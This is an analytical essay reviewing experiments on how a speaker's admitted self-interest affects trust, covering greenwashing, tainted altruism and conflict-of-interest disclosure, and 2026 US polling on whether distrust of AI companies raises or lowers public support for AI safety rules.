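Terwel's explanation is that the students already assumed the companies were acting mainly for economic reasons. In the first experiment, students assigned the companies' report rated, before reading it, how far its position was based on economic considerations (6.13 out of 7) and environmental ones (2.95). An economic argument therefore made the companies look frank and revealed nothing bad that the students hadn't already assumed. An environmental argument was more appealing in itself but suggested that the companies were hiding their real reason. The companies could mention the environment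 without losing trust as long as they also mentioned money.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Terwel measured perceived honesty and trust with very similar questions, asked together, so the answers were almost certain to be closely related. Growing Dutch exports also benefit the country, so a company that mentions them isn't clearly admitting a selfish motive.

Later experiments at Leiden used a blunter admission of self-interest. De Vries, Terwel and colleagues (2015), in *Sustainability or Profitability*, asked students about a fictitious company, Baptiste Oil and Gas, that was investing in carbon capture. De Vries (2014) gives the wording in *Pitfalls in the Communication about CO2 Capture and Storage*. On one version of its website, the company described rising seas and dying species and said it was investing "because of the natural environment". On the other, it said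 it was investing "because of the profit", and expected to export its expertise and sell its unused emission permits.

The researchers measured how strongly students suspected greenwashing, which means making a company look greener than it is. This suspicion is close to distrust of the speaker. In the first experiment, with 57 students, it averaged 5.50 out of 7 after the environmental reason and 3.56 after the commercial one. A further group, who read no reason, averaged 5.79. Students were already suspicious of an oil company, and the environmental reason did not measurably increase their suspicion, while the commercial reason reduced it.

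In a second experiment, with 46 students, average suspicion was 4.96 in one condition and 3.65 in the other. In the third, with 54 students, the company stated one motive and denied the other, saying for instance that it cared for the environment and did not intend to profit. Suspicion averaged 5.17 when the company denied wanting profit and 3.43 when it admitted wanting it, an effect size of 1.43.

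These effects are very large, but at least part of them may come from the questions. One question, the only one in the first experiment, asked whether Baptiste was trying to improve its reputation by presenting itself as environmentally friendly. A company that has just said it is investing for profit is not presenting itself that way, so students could give it a low score simply because they had understood the text.

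Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway. They registered their plan in advance, reworded that question, and recruited 516 people, mostly business students and their friends and relatives. About 175 of them read the two original versions about the oil company. Suspicion averaged 4.30 after the environmental reason and 4.41 after the commercial one. The effect was −0.09 (margin of error −0.38 to 0.21), slightly in the opposite direction to the original 0.98. An effect as large as the Dutch one would almost certainly have shown up.

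The replication also has weaknesses. Nearly half of the participants could not say afterwards which motive the company had given, although excluding them made little difference to the results. The original students took part in the Netherlands in 2010, when carbon capture was controversial there because of a plan to store carbon dioxide near the town of Barendrecht. Norwegians in 2023 had less reason to care about the subject, and may think better of oil companies than the Dutch do.

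Løhre and colleagues also asked how much people liked the company. People liked it least when it gave only the commercial reason, rating it about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than when it gave only the environmental one. A company that gave both reasons was liked about as well as one that mentioned only the environment. Naming both motives is the only approach that did well in both Terwel's experiment and the Norwegian one. The Norwegian team did not repeat Terwel's experiments on trust, so their findings don't overturn his result, but it rests on two small groups of students.

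### Good deeds that pay

Other research suggests the opposite, that an admitted profit makes a good act look worse. Newman and Cain (2014) called this effect *tainted altruism*. They reported four experiments in which people judged someone who did good and gained by it more harshly than someone who gained in an ordinary way and did no good.

In one experiment, described in *Time*, participants read about a man who offered to volunteer at the workplace of a woman he hoped to impress. Some read that she worked in a coffee shop, some that she worked in a homeless shelter, and some read both versions. Those who read only the shelter version thought worse of the man than those who read only the coffee shop version, even though his volunteering helped homeless people. Those who read both recognized that helping at a shelter was at least better than not helping. Hazlitt's *Why We Prefer Shameless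 Selfishness to Tainted Altruism* recounts another experiment, in which participants rated a business owner much more harshly for spending millions on charity in the hope of publicity than for spending millions on advertising.

Newman and Cain measured moral judgements of the person or company and, in some cases, whether participants would hire the person or buy the company's products. They did not ask whether the charity's cause was a good one. In a preregistered study of 501 people, Alcala, Johnson and four colleagues (2022) repeated two of the experiments and confirmed the original results. This makes tainted altruism better established than the advantage of admitting a profit motive.

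The two findings can both be true if people judge speakers against what they expected of them. People expect a charity to be selfless but not an oil company, so the oil company loses little by mentioning money. In 2016, Makov and Newman found that people disliked sustainability projects that also raised a company's profits, but Løhre and colleagues point out that the study used relatively green companies such as the clothing brand Patagonia. Chakravarti and Basso, in *An intentional profit-generating strategy can be detrimental to a sustainable organisation*, likewise found that profitability backfired on organisations with a sustainable purpose.

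A frontier developer that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety may resemble Patagonia more than Baptiste Oil and Gas. If so, it could lose goodwill by admitting that a safety rule would also help its business, whereas a chip maker that admitted the same thing would not. This is a guess, since none of these experiments involved an AI company.

People's judgments of a self-interested act also depend on what they compare it with. In an experiment about the clothing chain Gap, which gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease, participants rated the company poorly when reminded that it kept the other half. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, they rated it more highly if they also had to consider that Gap could have given nothing. Newman called the effect "pretty malleable". People might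 therefore judge a company that supports a useful but self-serving rule more generously if they compared it with one that supports no rule than if they judged it alone.

### What an attack on motives does

Participants in the studies so far judged a speaker's motives for themselves, but in politics an opponent usually tells people what those motives are. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested how people respond to personal attacks on scientists, first with 439 college students and then with 199 adults. Participants read scientific claims, each paired with a criticism. Some criticisms were about the evidence and others about the scientist. Participants then gave their attitude to the claim, so this study measured belief.

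Attacks on the scientist lowered acceptance of a claim about as much as attacks on the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered it about as much as an allegation of outright fraud. The fraud allegation deserves more weight, because fabricated data give a claim no support, while real data from a scientist with a financial interest still give it some. Participants who treated the two alike were overreacting to the conflict of interest or underreacting to the fraud. Either way, a critic who can't fault the evidence can lower acceptance about as much by attacking the scientist, and conflicts of interest are much easier to find than fraud.

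People can doubt a claim more without supporting a policy less. Terwel tested support directly in an experiment with 75 students. They read about "Organization A", which was either for or against carbon capture. Half read that it was known for honesty. The other half read that it had often misled people when its interests required it, and that a journalism board had ranked it among the least reliable organisations. The students then said whether they would support the use of carbon capture and pay more for products made with it. The table gives their average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7.

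| Organisation's reputation | It favours carbon capture | It opposes carbon capture |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.78 | 4.11 |
| Dishonest | 3.59 | 4.72 |

Students who read about the dishonest organisation found carbon capture less acceptable when the organisation supported it than when it opposed it, an effect of about 0.9. The honest organisation's position had no statistically reliable influence. In a companion experiment, Terwel varied competence instead, and students followed a competent organisation but ignored an incompetent one. Only dishonest advice led them to do the opposite, much like the listener in the earlier calculations who decides that an advocate gains mainly from bad rules.

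Terwel's experiment is the clearest evidence in the group that distrust of an advocate can reduce support for what he advocates. After students read about proven deception by the organisation, their trust in it fell from 5.11 to 3.05, and their acceptance of carbon capture under its sponsorship fell by 1.2 points. Proven deception is a much more serious charge than a share sale, so an ordinary suspicion of motives would presumably lower trust by less, and support by even less.

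Students' beliefs about carbon capture changed less clearly than their willingness to accept it. Those who distrusted a supporter of the technology tended to see smaller benefits in it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance, and it did not explain their opposition. Some apparently turned against the proposal without changing their minds about what it would do.

Critics may also object to advocacy itself, regardless of what the advocate stands to gain. Scientists often worry that they will lose credibility if they recommend policies as well as reporting facts. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictitious climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy. His credibility was high and nearly the same for five of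 the six statements, including his call for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the statements.

Kotcher's team measured trust in the speaker, with the largest and most varied sample of any study here. Their result suggests that taking a side does not in itself make people suspicious. The nuclear case counts against the idea that surprising advice is persuasive, because people hardly expect a climate scientist to campaign for reactors. Perhaps some readers disliked the policy so much that they trusted the scientist less, which would fit Wood's limit, but one statement out of six is weak evidence for any explanation. The scientist had no financial stake in what he recommended, so the result applies better to an academic who supports AI licensing than to an executive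 who does.

### Telling people about the conflict

Advisers are often required to disclose conflicts of interest so that listeners can discount their advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed how this can go wrong. In the experiment, 147 students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins briefly, from a distance, and guessed its value with the help of a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators were always paid more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimator was accurate, but others were paid more when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators they advised learned of this conflict.

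When estimators didn't know about the conflict of interest, the conflicted advisers suggested about $20 on average, and the estimators guessed about $17. When estimators knew, the advisers suggested about $24, and the estimators guessed about $18. Disclosure made estimators more cautious, and they guessed about $6 below the suggestion instead of $3. But the advisers raised their suggestions by more than this extra discount, and estimators earned less than those who were not told of the conflict. The experiment measured belief by how far people acted on a factual claim.

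Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount their advice, as advisers do in the theory of cheap talk. They may also have felt that listeners who had been warned could protect themselves. In either case, the harm came from how advisers responded to the disclosure, so it depends on whether they can still change their advice. An AI executive who has already published a proposal can't exaggerate it further after a journalist reports his shareholdings, though he may well exaggerate the next one.

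In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest face to face, people trusted him less but felt more pressure to follow his advice, and their compliance rose. Refusing would have implied that they thought him corrupt, or would have denied him a benefit that they now knew he wanted. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

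A voter who reads about Anthropic's share sale at home is under no such pressure and would probably just trust the company less. A legislator meeting the company's lobbyist in person might feel some of that pressure. Her easiest protection would be to learn about the company's interests from her staff and decide after the meeting.

Disclosure can even raise trust. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018), Sah, Malaviya and Thompson found that readers who did not think carefully about a blogger's disclosure sometimes took it as a sign that he knew his subject, while those who thought about it were warier. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse a payment that created a conflict of interest. Many refused it when they knew they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure worked best in this case because advisers who refused the payment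 no longer had a financial stake in their advice, so listeners did not have to correct for one.

### Small samples, students and invented companies

The table sorts the studies by what they measured. Terwel's effect sizes follow from the averages he reported.

| Study | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walster, Aronson and Abrahams | Policy support | A criminal persuaded people when he argued against his interest |
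| Eagly, Wood and Chaiken | Trust, policy support | Either kind of suspected bias made the speaker less persuasive |
| Terwel, on economic arguments | Trust | Higher when the argument fitted the expected motive, d = 0.45 and about 0.96 |
| De Vries and colleagues | Trust (suspected greenwashing) | Less suspicion after an admitted profit motive, d = 0.98 to 1.43 |
| Løhre and colleagues | Trust (suspected greenwashing) | No reliable difference, d = −0.09 |
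| Newman and Cain | Moral judgement of the doer | Lower when a good deed also paid |
| Barnes and colleagues | Belief | Alleged conflict of interest about as harmful as alleged fraud |
| Terwel, on dishonest backers | Policy support | Lower when a dishonest organisation was in favour, d = about 0.9 |
| Kotcher and colleagues | Trust | No loss from advocacy in general, some from backing nuclear power |
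| Cain, Loewenstein and Moore | Belief | Disclosure left estimators worse off |
| Sah, Loewenstein and Cain | Trust, compliance | Disclosure lowered trust but raised pressure to comply |

Significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the true effect. With 23 people in each group, as in the second greenwashing experiment, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least 0.59. If the true effect were 0.2, about one such experiment in ten would find a significant difference, and it would overstate the effect roughly threefold. Journals have long preferred significant results, so published effects from groups of this size are likely to shrink when someone repeats the work with more people.

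Many of the participants were students, which matters most for results that depend on what people already expect of companies. Students at Leiden in 2010 and people recruited by Norwegian business students in 2023 gave different answers to almost the same question. A 60-year-old American whose pension is mostly in technology shares might answer differently from both groups.

The invented scenarios probably make motives look more powerful than they are. Participants knew only what the researchers had told them about Organization A, heard from nobody else, and answered within minutes. People who judge an AI bill may already have opinions about Elon Musk, belong to a party and know someone who lost a job. *Meta-analyses of fifteen determinants of public opinion about climate change taxes and laws* (Bergquist, Nilsson and colleagues, 2022) combined 89 datasets. Of the fifteen factors it compared,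 support correlated most strongly with whether people thought the measure was fair and effective. People may call a law fair because they like it, but these correlations suggest that the content of a law matters a good deal to the public once there is a real law to consider.

Carbon capture also differs from most AI safety measures in a way that could reverse Terwel's result. The companies themselves would build and run the technology, so people who think they are dishonest have a good reason to oppose it. An audit requirement, by contrast, restrains the company that asks for it, so distrust of that company may increase support for the audit.

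## What polls show about AI companies' motives

If distrust of AI companies can increase support for rules that restrain them, many people should both distrust the companies and want the rules. Pollsters asked Americans about both attitudes in 2026, but asked about trust far more often than about motives. Trust covers more than motives, since someone may distrust an executive because he seems greedy, reckless or unfamiliar.

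### Doubting a proposal and doubting a warning

The polling company Verasight asked the most direct question about motives in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It told 1,690 American adults that AI companies had proposed regulations for the industry, and asked them what they thought the proposals were for.

| The proposals are mainly meant to | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
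| Benefit the companies | 43% | 53% | 39% |
| Protect the public | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| Do both equally | 15% | 12% | 14% |
| Not sure | 33% | 24% | 38% |

Among people who gave an opinion, 64% thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit and 14% for the public's. Among all respondents, young adults were much more likely than older people to choose the companies' benefit, but about half of that gap exists because older people were more often unsure. Among those with an opinion, 71% of the youngest group and 64% of the oldest chose the companies' benefit.

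Verasight's suspicious answer described companies as "shaping regulations in ways that favor established players and block competition", which is a charge of regulatory capture. Respondents who thought the companies wanted publicity, or weak rules that would prevent stronger ones, had no better answer to choose. Choosing the favourable answer also meant accepting a strong claim, that the companies were "genuinely trying to prevent harm". Verasight named no particular proposal, so some respondents may have been thinking of a licensing law and others of no proposal at all.

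More people choose a favourable answer when it is milder. In January 2026 Morning Consult asked about events where technology leaders meet officials, in a poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. 42% said such events gave companies undue influence, almost the same share as chose the suspicious answer in June. But 35% said the events let policymakers hear the industry's concerns, nearly four times the share that credited the companies with protecting the public. Many Americans apparently accept that companies may lobby, without believing that they do it for others' benefit.

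Politico's September poll was about a different suspicion, that AI leaders don't believe their own warnings. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's call for a slowdown. About half said that AI leaders who warned the technology could kill humanity genuinely believed it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the sceptics "a loud minority".

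The difference between 43% in June and 26% in September doesn't show that suspicion fell, because Verasight asked why companies propose rules, while Politico asked whether their leaders believe what they say about the danger. Someone can think that Amodei is frightened and also that his rules would suit Anthropic, as Karpf did. Nobody asked the same people both questions, so the polls can't show how many have both doubts.

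Fewer respondents think the warning is marketing than doubt a company's proposal, but the marketing view could do more damage to AI regulation as a whole. It gives people a reason to worry less about the danger, and so to see less need for any rule against it, whoever wrote the rule. People who doubt a company's proposal, by contrast, have a reason to examine it or to prefer somebody else's.

However, people can believe in the danger without trusting those who warn of it. In Politico's poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while half thought the leaders were sincere. So at least roughly one person in ten must have taken the danger seriously without being convinced of the leaders' sincerity.

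Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a survey from March and April in which people answered open-ended questions. Elon Musk's warnings about AI impressed many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk, according to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026).

### Distrust of the companies and support for rules

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

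If 74% of Americans distrust AI leaders and 86% support the standards, then at least 60% do both. That means at least four in five of those who distrust the leaders support the standards. The published totals don't show whether support is higher in this group than among the 24% who trust the leaders, who could be almost unanimous in favour or much more divided.

The same calculation applies to Verasight's survey, in which 89% supported having third-party evaluators review the most powerful systems before release. Even if every opponent of these reviews thought that companies proposed rules for their own benefit, about three quarters of the people who thought this would still support the reviews. The same share, 89%, wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system it found to pose a risk. Verasight's *What do Americans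 from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported third-party review.

So widespread suspicion of AI companies coexists with widespread support for rules. But neither pollster told people that an AI company had proposed these rules, and Verasight asked about the rules before it asked about motives. A person might support independent review in general but oppose it on learning that Anthropic wanted it. Testing this requires an experiment that varies who is said to propose the rules.

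Rules also remain popular when pollsters mention a drawback. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, cites a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 72% said that independent experts should test AI products. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative in the poll. The institute campaigns for such standards, so it is worth checking which alternatives it offered before relying on that result.

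In a survey published by the AI company Anthropic, more than 70% of Americans wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm, the most popular answer. Anthropic had little to gain by publishing that result, so it is more believable than company polls usually are.

People are less united about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 28% of voters chose the technology industry to oversee AI, compared with 26% for state governments, 24% for Congress and 11% for the president. Industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together received 61%. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people ranked AI companies fourth among the bodies that should decide how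 advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

When Verasight asked who should generally have the last word if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% of respondents chose the government, 15% chose the company, and 35% were unsure. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% didn't know enough about the dispute to say.

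### Why distrust can increase demand for rules

An audit is worth more to someone who expects the company to hide problems. Suppose an audit would find 80% of the dangerous flaws that a company would otherwise conceal. Someone who trusts the company might think it would conceal a flaw 5% of the time, and expect the audit to reduce this to 1%. Someone who distrusts it might think it would conceal a flaw 40% of the time, and expect the audit to reduce this to 8%. The second person expects the audit to prevent eight times as much concealment, so he will accept much greater drawbacks to have it.

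His support depends on whether he trusts the auditor. If he thinks the auditor hopes for a job at the company and would report only 10% of hidden flaws, he expects the audit to reduce concealment from 40% to 36%. The audit is then worth no more to him than to the trusting person. Distrust of those who enforce rules can therefore reduce the demand for rules that distrust of the company creates.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer made a general argument of this kind in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010). They found that countries with less trust tend to have more government regulation. In their model, distrust makes people demand regulation, and regulation discourages trust, so a country can stay stuck with little trust and many rules. The model also implies that people in distrustful countries will want the government to intervene even when they know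 it is corrupt, because they expect unrestrained businesses to behave worse. Surveys of individuals supported this.

Research on other industries has also linked distrust of companies to support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who trusted industry less were more likely to support limits on fossil fuel use, and people who distrusted businesses were more likely to support punitive environmental policies. In another cited study, people who trusted the fuel industry were less likely to support regulating petrol supplies.

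American opinion about AI resembles opinion in the distrustful countries in Aghion's model. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, the lowest figure of any country in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Yet 41% worry that federal rules will not go far enough, while 27% worry they will go too far. Many people seem to want regulation by a government they don't much trust, because they trust AI companies even less.

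In these studies, the company is the party that the rules restrain. If people think the company wrote the rules, distrust of it may instead make them less likely to support those rules. Someone who distrusts Anthropic may want an outside audit of it but doubt an audit that Anthropic designed. Their response to an actual bill may depend on whether they first notice that it restrains the company or that the company supports it.

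### Trust, fear and support in the AIMS survey

To learn whether people who distrust AI companies are more likely to support rules, researchers need each person's answers on both subjects. The polls described so far give only totals for each question, but Bullock and colleagues had individual answers from 1,099 American adults in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of May to July 2023.

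The researchers measured trust in companies by averaging answers to three questions. One asked how far people trusted companies as a part of AI systems, and another asked whether an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions. The third, which was close to a question about motives, asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to "put safety over profits". Going by the average score, "no" answers outnumbered "yes" answers by about 27 percentage points.

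The researchers then estimated how strongly several opinions were associated with support for two groups of measures. The first group would slow AI development through regulation or public campaigns. The second would ban AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI. The table shows how much support differed, in standard deviations (the typical spread of answers), when an opinion was one standard deviation stronger, holding constant the other measured factors, such as age, sex, income and politics. The second and fourth columns of figures also hold constant how dangerous people thought AI was.

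| Opinion | Slowdown | Slowdown, allowing for perceived risk | Bans | Bans, allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

People who distrusted the companies were more likely to support a slowdown, but the difference was moderate. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation below average (about 1.8 points lower on a seven-point scale) scored about 0.4 points higher on support for a slowdown than someone with average trust.

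Among people who see the same amount of danger in AI, that difference is about half as large, and the link with bans disappears. Distrust may work partly by making AI seem more dangerous, since a powerful technology is more frightening in the hands of careless people. But the figures would look the same if fear of AI had led people to distrust those who make it. Either way, belief in the danger predicted support for rules much better than distrust of the companies did.

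Bullock and colleagues conclude that greater trust in government goes with more support for regulation. However, two of the three questions they used to measure trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which isn't the same as trusting them to do it well. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the link weakened from about 0.2 to 0.09 for both kinds of measure.

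The simple correlation between trust in governments and support for a slowdown was negative, at −0.28. People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and the technology itself, and such people see less need for rules. Trust in government goes with more support only after accounting for trust in the companies and the technology. A campaign that raised trust in every institution at once might therefore reduce demand for AI rules.

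In the 2023 AIMS survey, distrust of AI companies and support for regulation went together. This fits the idea that distrust raises demand for rules, but as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge, a survey taken at one time can't establish cause. The survey also took place before Anthropic's support for state laws made the company the main target of accusations of regulatory capture, and its questions were about trust in companies to build AI, not to write rules for it.

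### The reasons people give for rejecting the warning

Polls with fixed answers can make a suspicion look more common than it is, because they suggest it to people who would not have thought of it. Answers in people's own words avoid this problem. In 2023 AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, researchers showed the statement to 1,101 Americans online, asked whether they agreed, and asked them to explain why. They then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

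| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Suspicion of the signatories' motives was not among the recurring reasons for rejecting the extinction warning. The researchers listed even a reason that only two people gave, that AI can't do harm because it has no body, so they would probably have listed suspicion of motives if more than a handful had raised it. In mid-2023, people who rejected the warning mostly doubted the danger or thought something else was more urgent.

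This evidence is limited because the participants were not a representative sample, and people don't always know or admit why they disagree with something. The statement is a single sentence that doesn't name a company or propose a law, so many participants may have had nobody in particular to suspect. The evidence also predates the accusations of 2025 and 2026, which may have introduced more people to the idea.

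More recently, the polling company YouGov used an AI interviewer to let Americans talk freely about AI, and 32% of those interviewed discussed corporate responsibility. That theme included concern about developers' profit motives and about whether companies explain their products properly, so fewer than 32% may have questioned anyone's motives. The interviews were about AI in general, so they don't show why people rejected a warning or a rule.

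### Opinion outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence is American, and opinion about AI differs greatly between countries. In the AI Index, an average of 54% of respondents across the countries surveyed trust their own government to regulate AI, compared with 81% in Singapore. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

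Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that distrust of AI products was concentrated almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, people who trusted AI outnumbered those who distrusted it by about 50 percentage points on average. Trust in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rose over the year in nearly every country the report tracked, but in the United States, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust.

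Neither report measured what people think of AI companies' motives. A person in Brazil may trust ChatGPT to answer a question correctly and still think that OpenAI lobbies for its own benefit. But people in the United States are probably more willing to believe the accusation of self-interest than people in countries where both the products and the regulators are trusted. The argument that distrust raises demand for rules would also be weaker in those countries.

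### What a poll answer is worth at an election

Large majorities for AI rules are partly a product of how pollsters word their questions. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, 71% of Americans in 2023 supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the survey instead asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said yes. The two figures add up to 108%, so some of the support depended on whether the question asked about support or opposition.

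Poll results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure". Verasight found 89% in favour of independent review, but didn't offer that answer. When it did offer it, on a question about who should have the last word on safety, a third of people chose it, so some of the 89% probably had no firm opinion. Quinnipiac's 86% support for the standards is more convincing because it is a share of all respondents, including the roughly 5% who neither supported nor opposed them.

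Pollsters and their clients can also have a conflict of interest. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Washington technology think tank ITIF called an AI survey by the firm Blue Rose Research "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". ITIF argued that the poll should have asked how well governments help workers who lose their jobs. ITIF also has policies to promote. Campaign groups and an AI company paid for several of the polls cited here. The results of those polls deserve the most weight where university and media polls agree with them, as they do on the general popularity of safety standards.

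The polls agree less about whether people want to stop AI development or only slow it. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Advocates who cite Politico's 48% as support for a halt should expect many of those respondents to choose a milder option when one is available.

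People who support AI rules may still not base their votes on them. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 2% of voters named AI the most important issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher.

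This is because voters cared more about other issues, not because supporters of regulation stayed at home on election day. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), which checked official voting records, found that voters favoured government regulation more than non-voters did and were more sceptical of AI.

AI seems much more important to voters when polls ask about it directly. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters could say this without putting AI ahead of prices, crime or health care, which they had to do to choose AI in Puck's survey.

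Puck and Jain's surveys predate the alarm in September, which may have made AI more important to voters. Even then, worried voters had no obvious party to choose. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither.

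A legislator who ignores the 86% may therefore lose few votes at the next election, which gives organised opponents more influence. An accusation of regulatory capture may help defeat a bill even if it doesn't change the public's mind, by giving a few undecided legislators a reason to vote against it.

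## Experiments on messages about AI rules

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people turn against an AI rule when they learn what its proposer would gain from it. Two experiments varied who writes or proposes a rule but did not mention what the writer or proposer would gain. Others varied the wording of the rule, the argument for it or the person who delivered a warning.

### Rules from governments and from technology firms

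The largest of these experiments covered seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of invented options with randomly chosen features and works out from their choices how much each feature matters. In this case the options were proposals for regulating AI, and each proposal had three features:

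- *Purpose.* The rule would strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- *Author.* Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rule.
- *Level.* The rule would apply either nationally or internationally.

Each participant chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A computer set the features at random, so the safety proposals as a group had the same mix of authors and levels as the innovation proposals. Any difference in how often people chose the two kinds of proposal must therefore come from their purpose.

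Participants chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (roughly 56% against 44%). They chose proposals from government authorities only about 3 points more often than those from technology firms. Both gaps understate people's preferences, because the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs and the same author in about 43%. Participants chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time when the purposes differed, and the government's proposal about 53% of the time when the authors differed.

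By these estimates, participants would prefer a safety rule written by technology firms to an innovation rule written by a government. The order of the proposals affected choices more than the author did, with participants choosing the first one 56% of the time. The preference for government authors was 3 to 4 points weaker in the first set of questions than in later ones, so it must have been close to zero at the start.

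The preference for government also varied by country and subject. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authors, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all countries, people preferred government for policing and warfare but not for the workplace. People who trusted technology companies more still preferred government, but less strongly.

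The experiment comes fairly close to testing suspicion, because people who think technology firms write rules for their own benefit could have chosen accordingly. If that suspicion strongly reduced support, the gap would probably be more than 3 points. But people may also prefer governments because they think elected officials have more right to make rules, whatever the firms want. The proposals also described firms developing rules themselves, while Anthropic has asked governments to pass laws. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't measure whether a proposal's author changed people's trust or their belief in the danger.

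Their seven-country survey also complicates the AIMS finding that people who distrusted AI companies were more likely to support a slowdown. Trust in technology firms had no significant link with agreeing that AI requires regulation, after controlling for perceived AI risk and other characteristics. The two surveys asked about different measures, and a slowdown restrains companies more clearly than "regulation" does.

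In June 2026, Verasight asked Americans about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half of the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference that could just about be due to chance with around 850 people in each group. The gap was larger among Republicans, whose support was 48% with his name and 59% without it.

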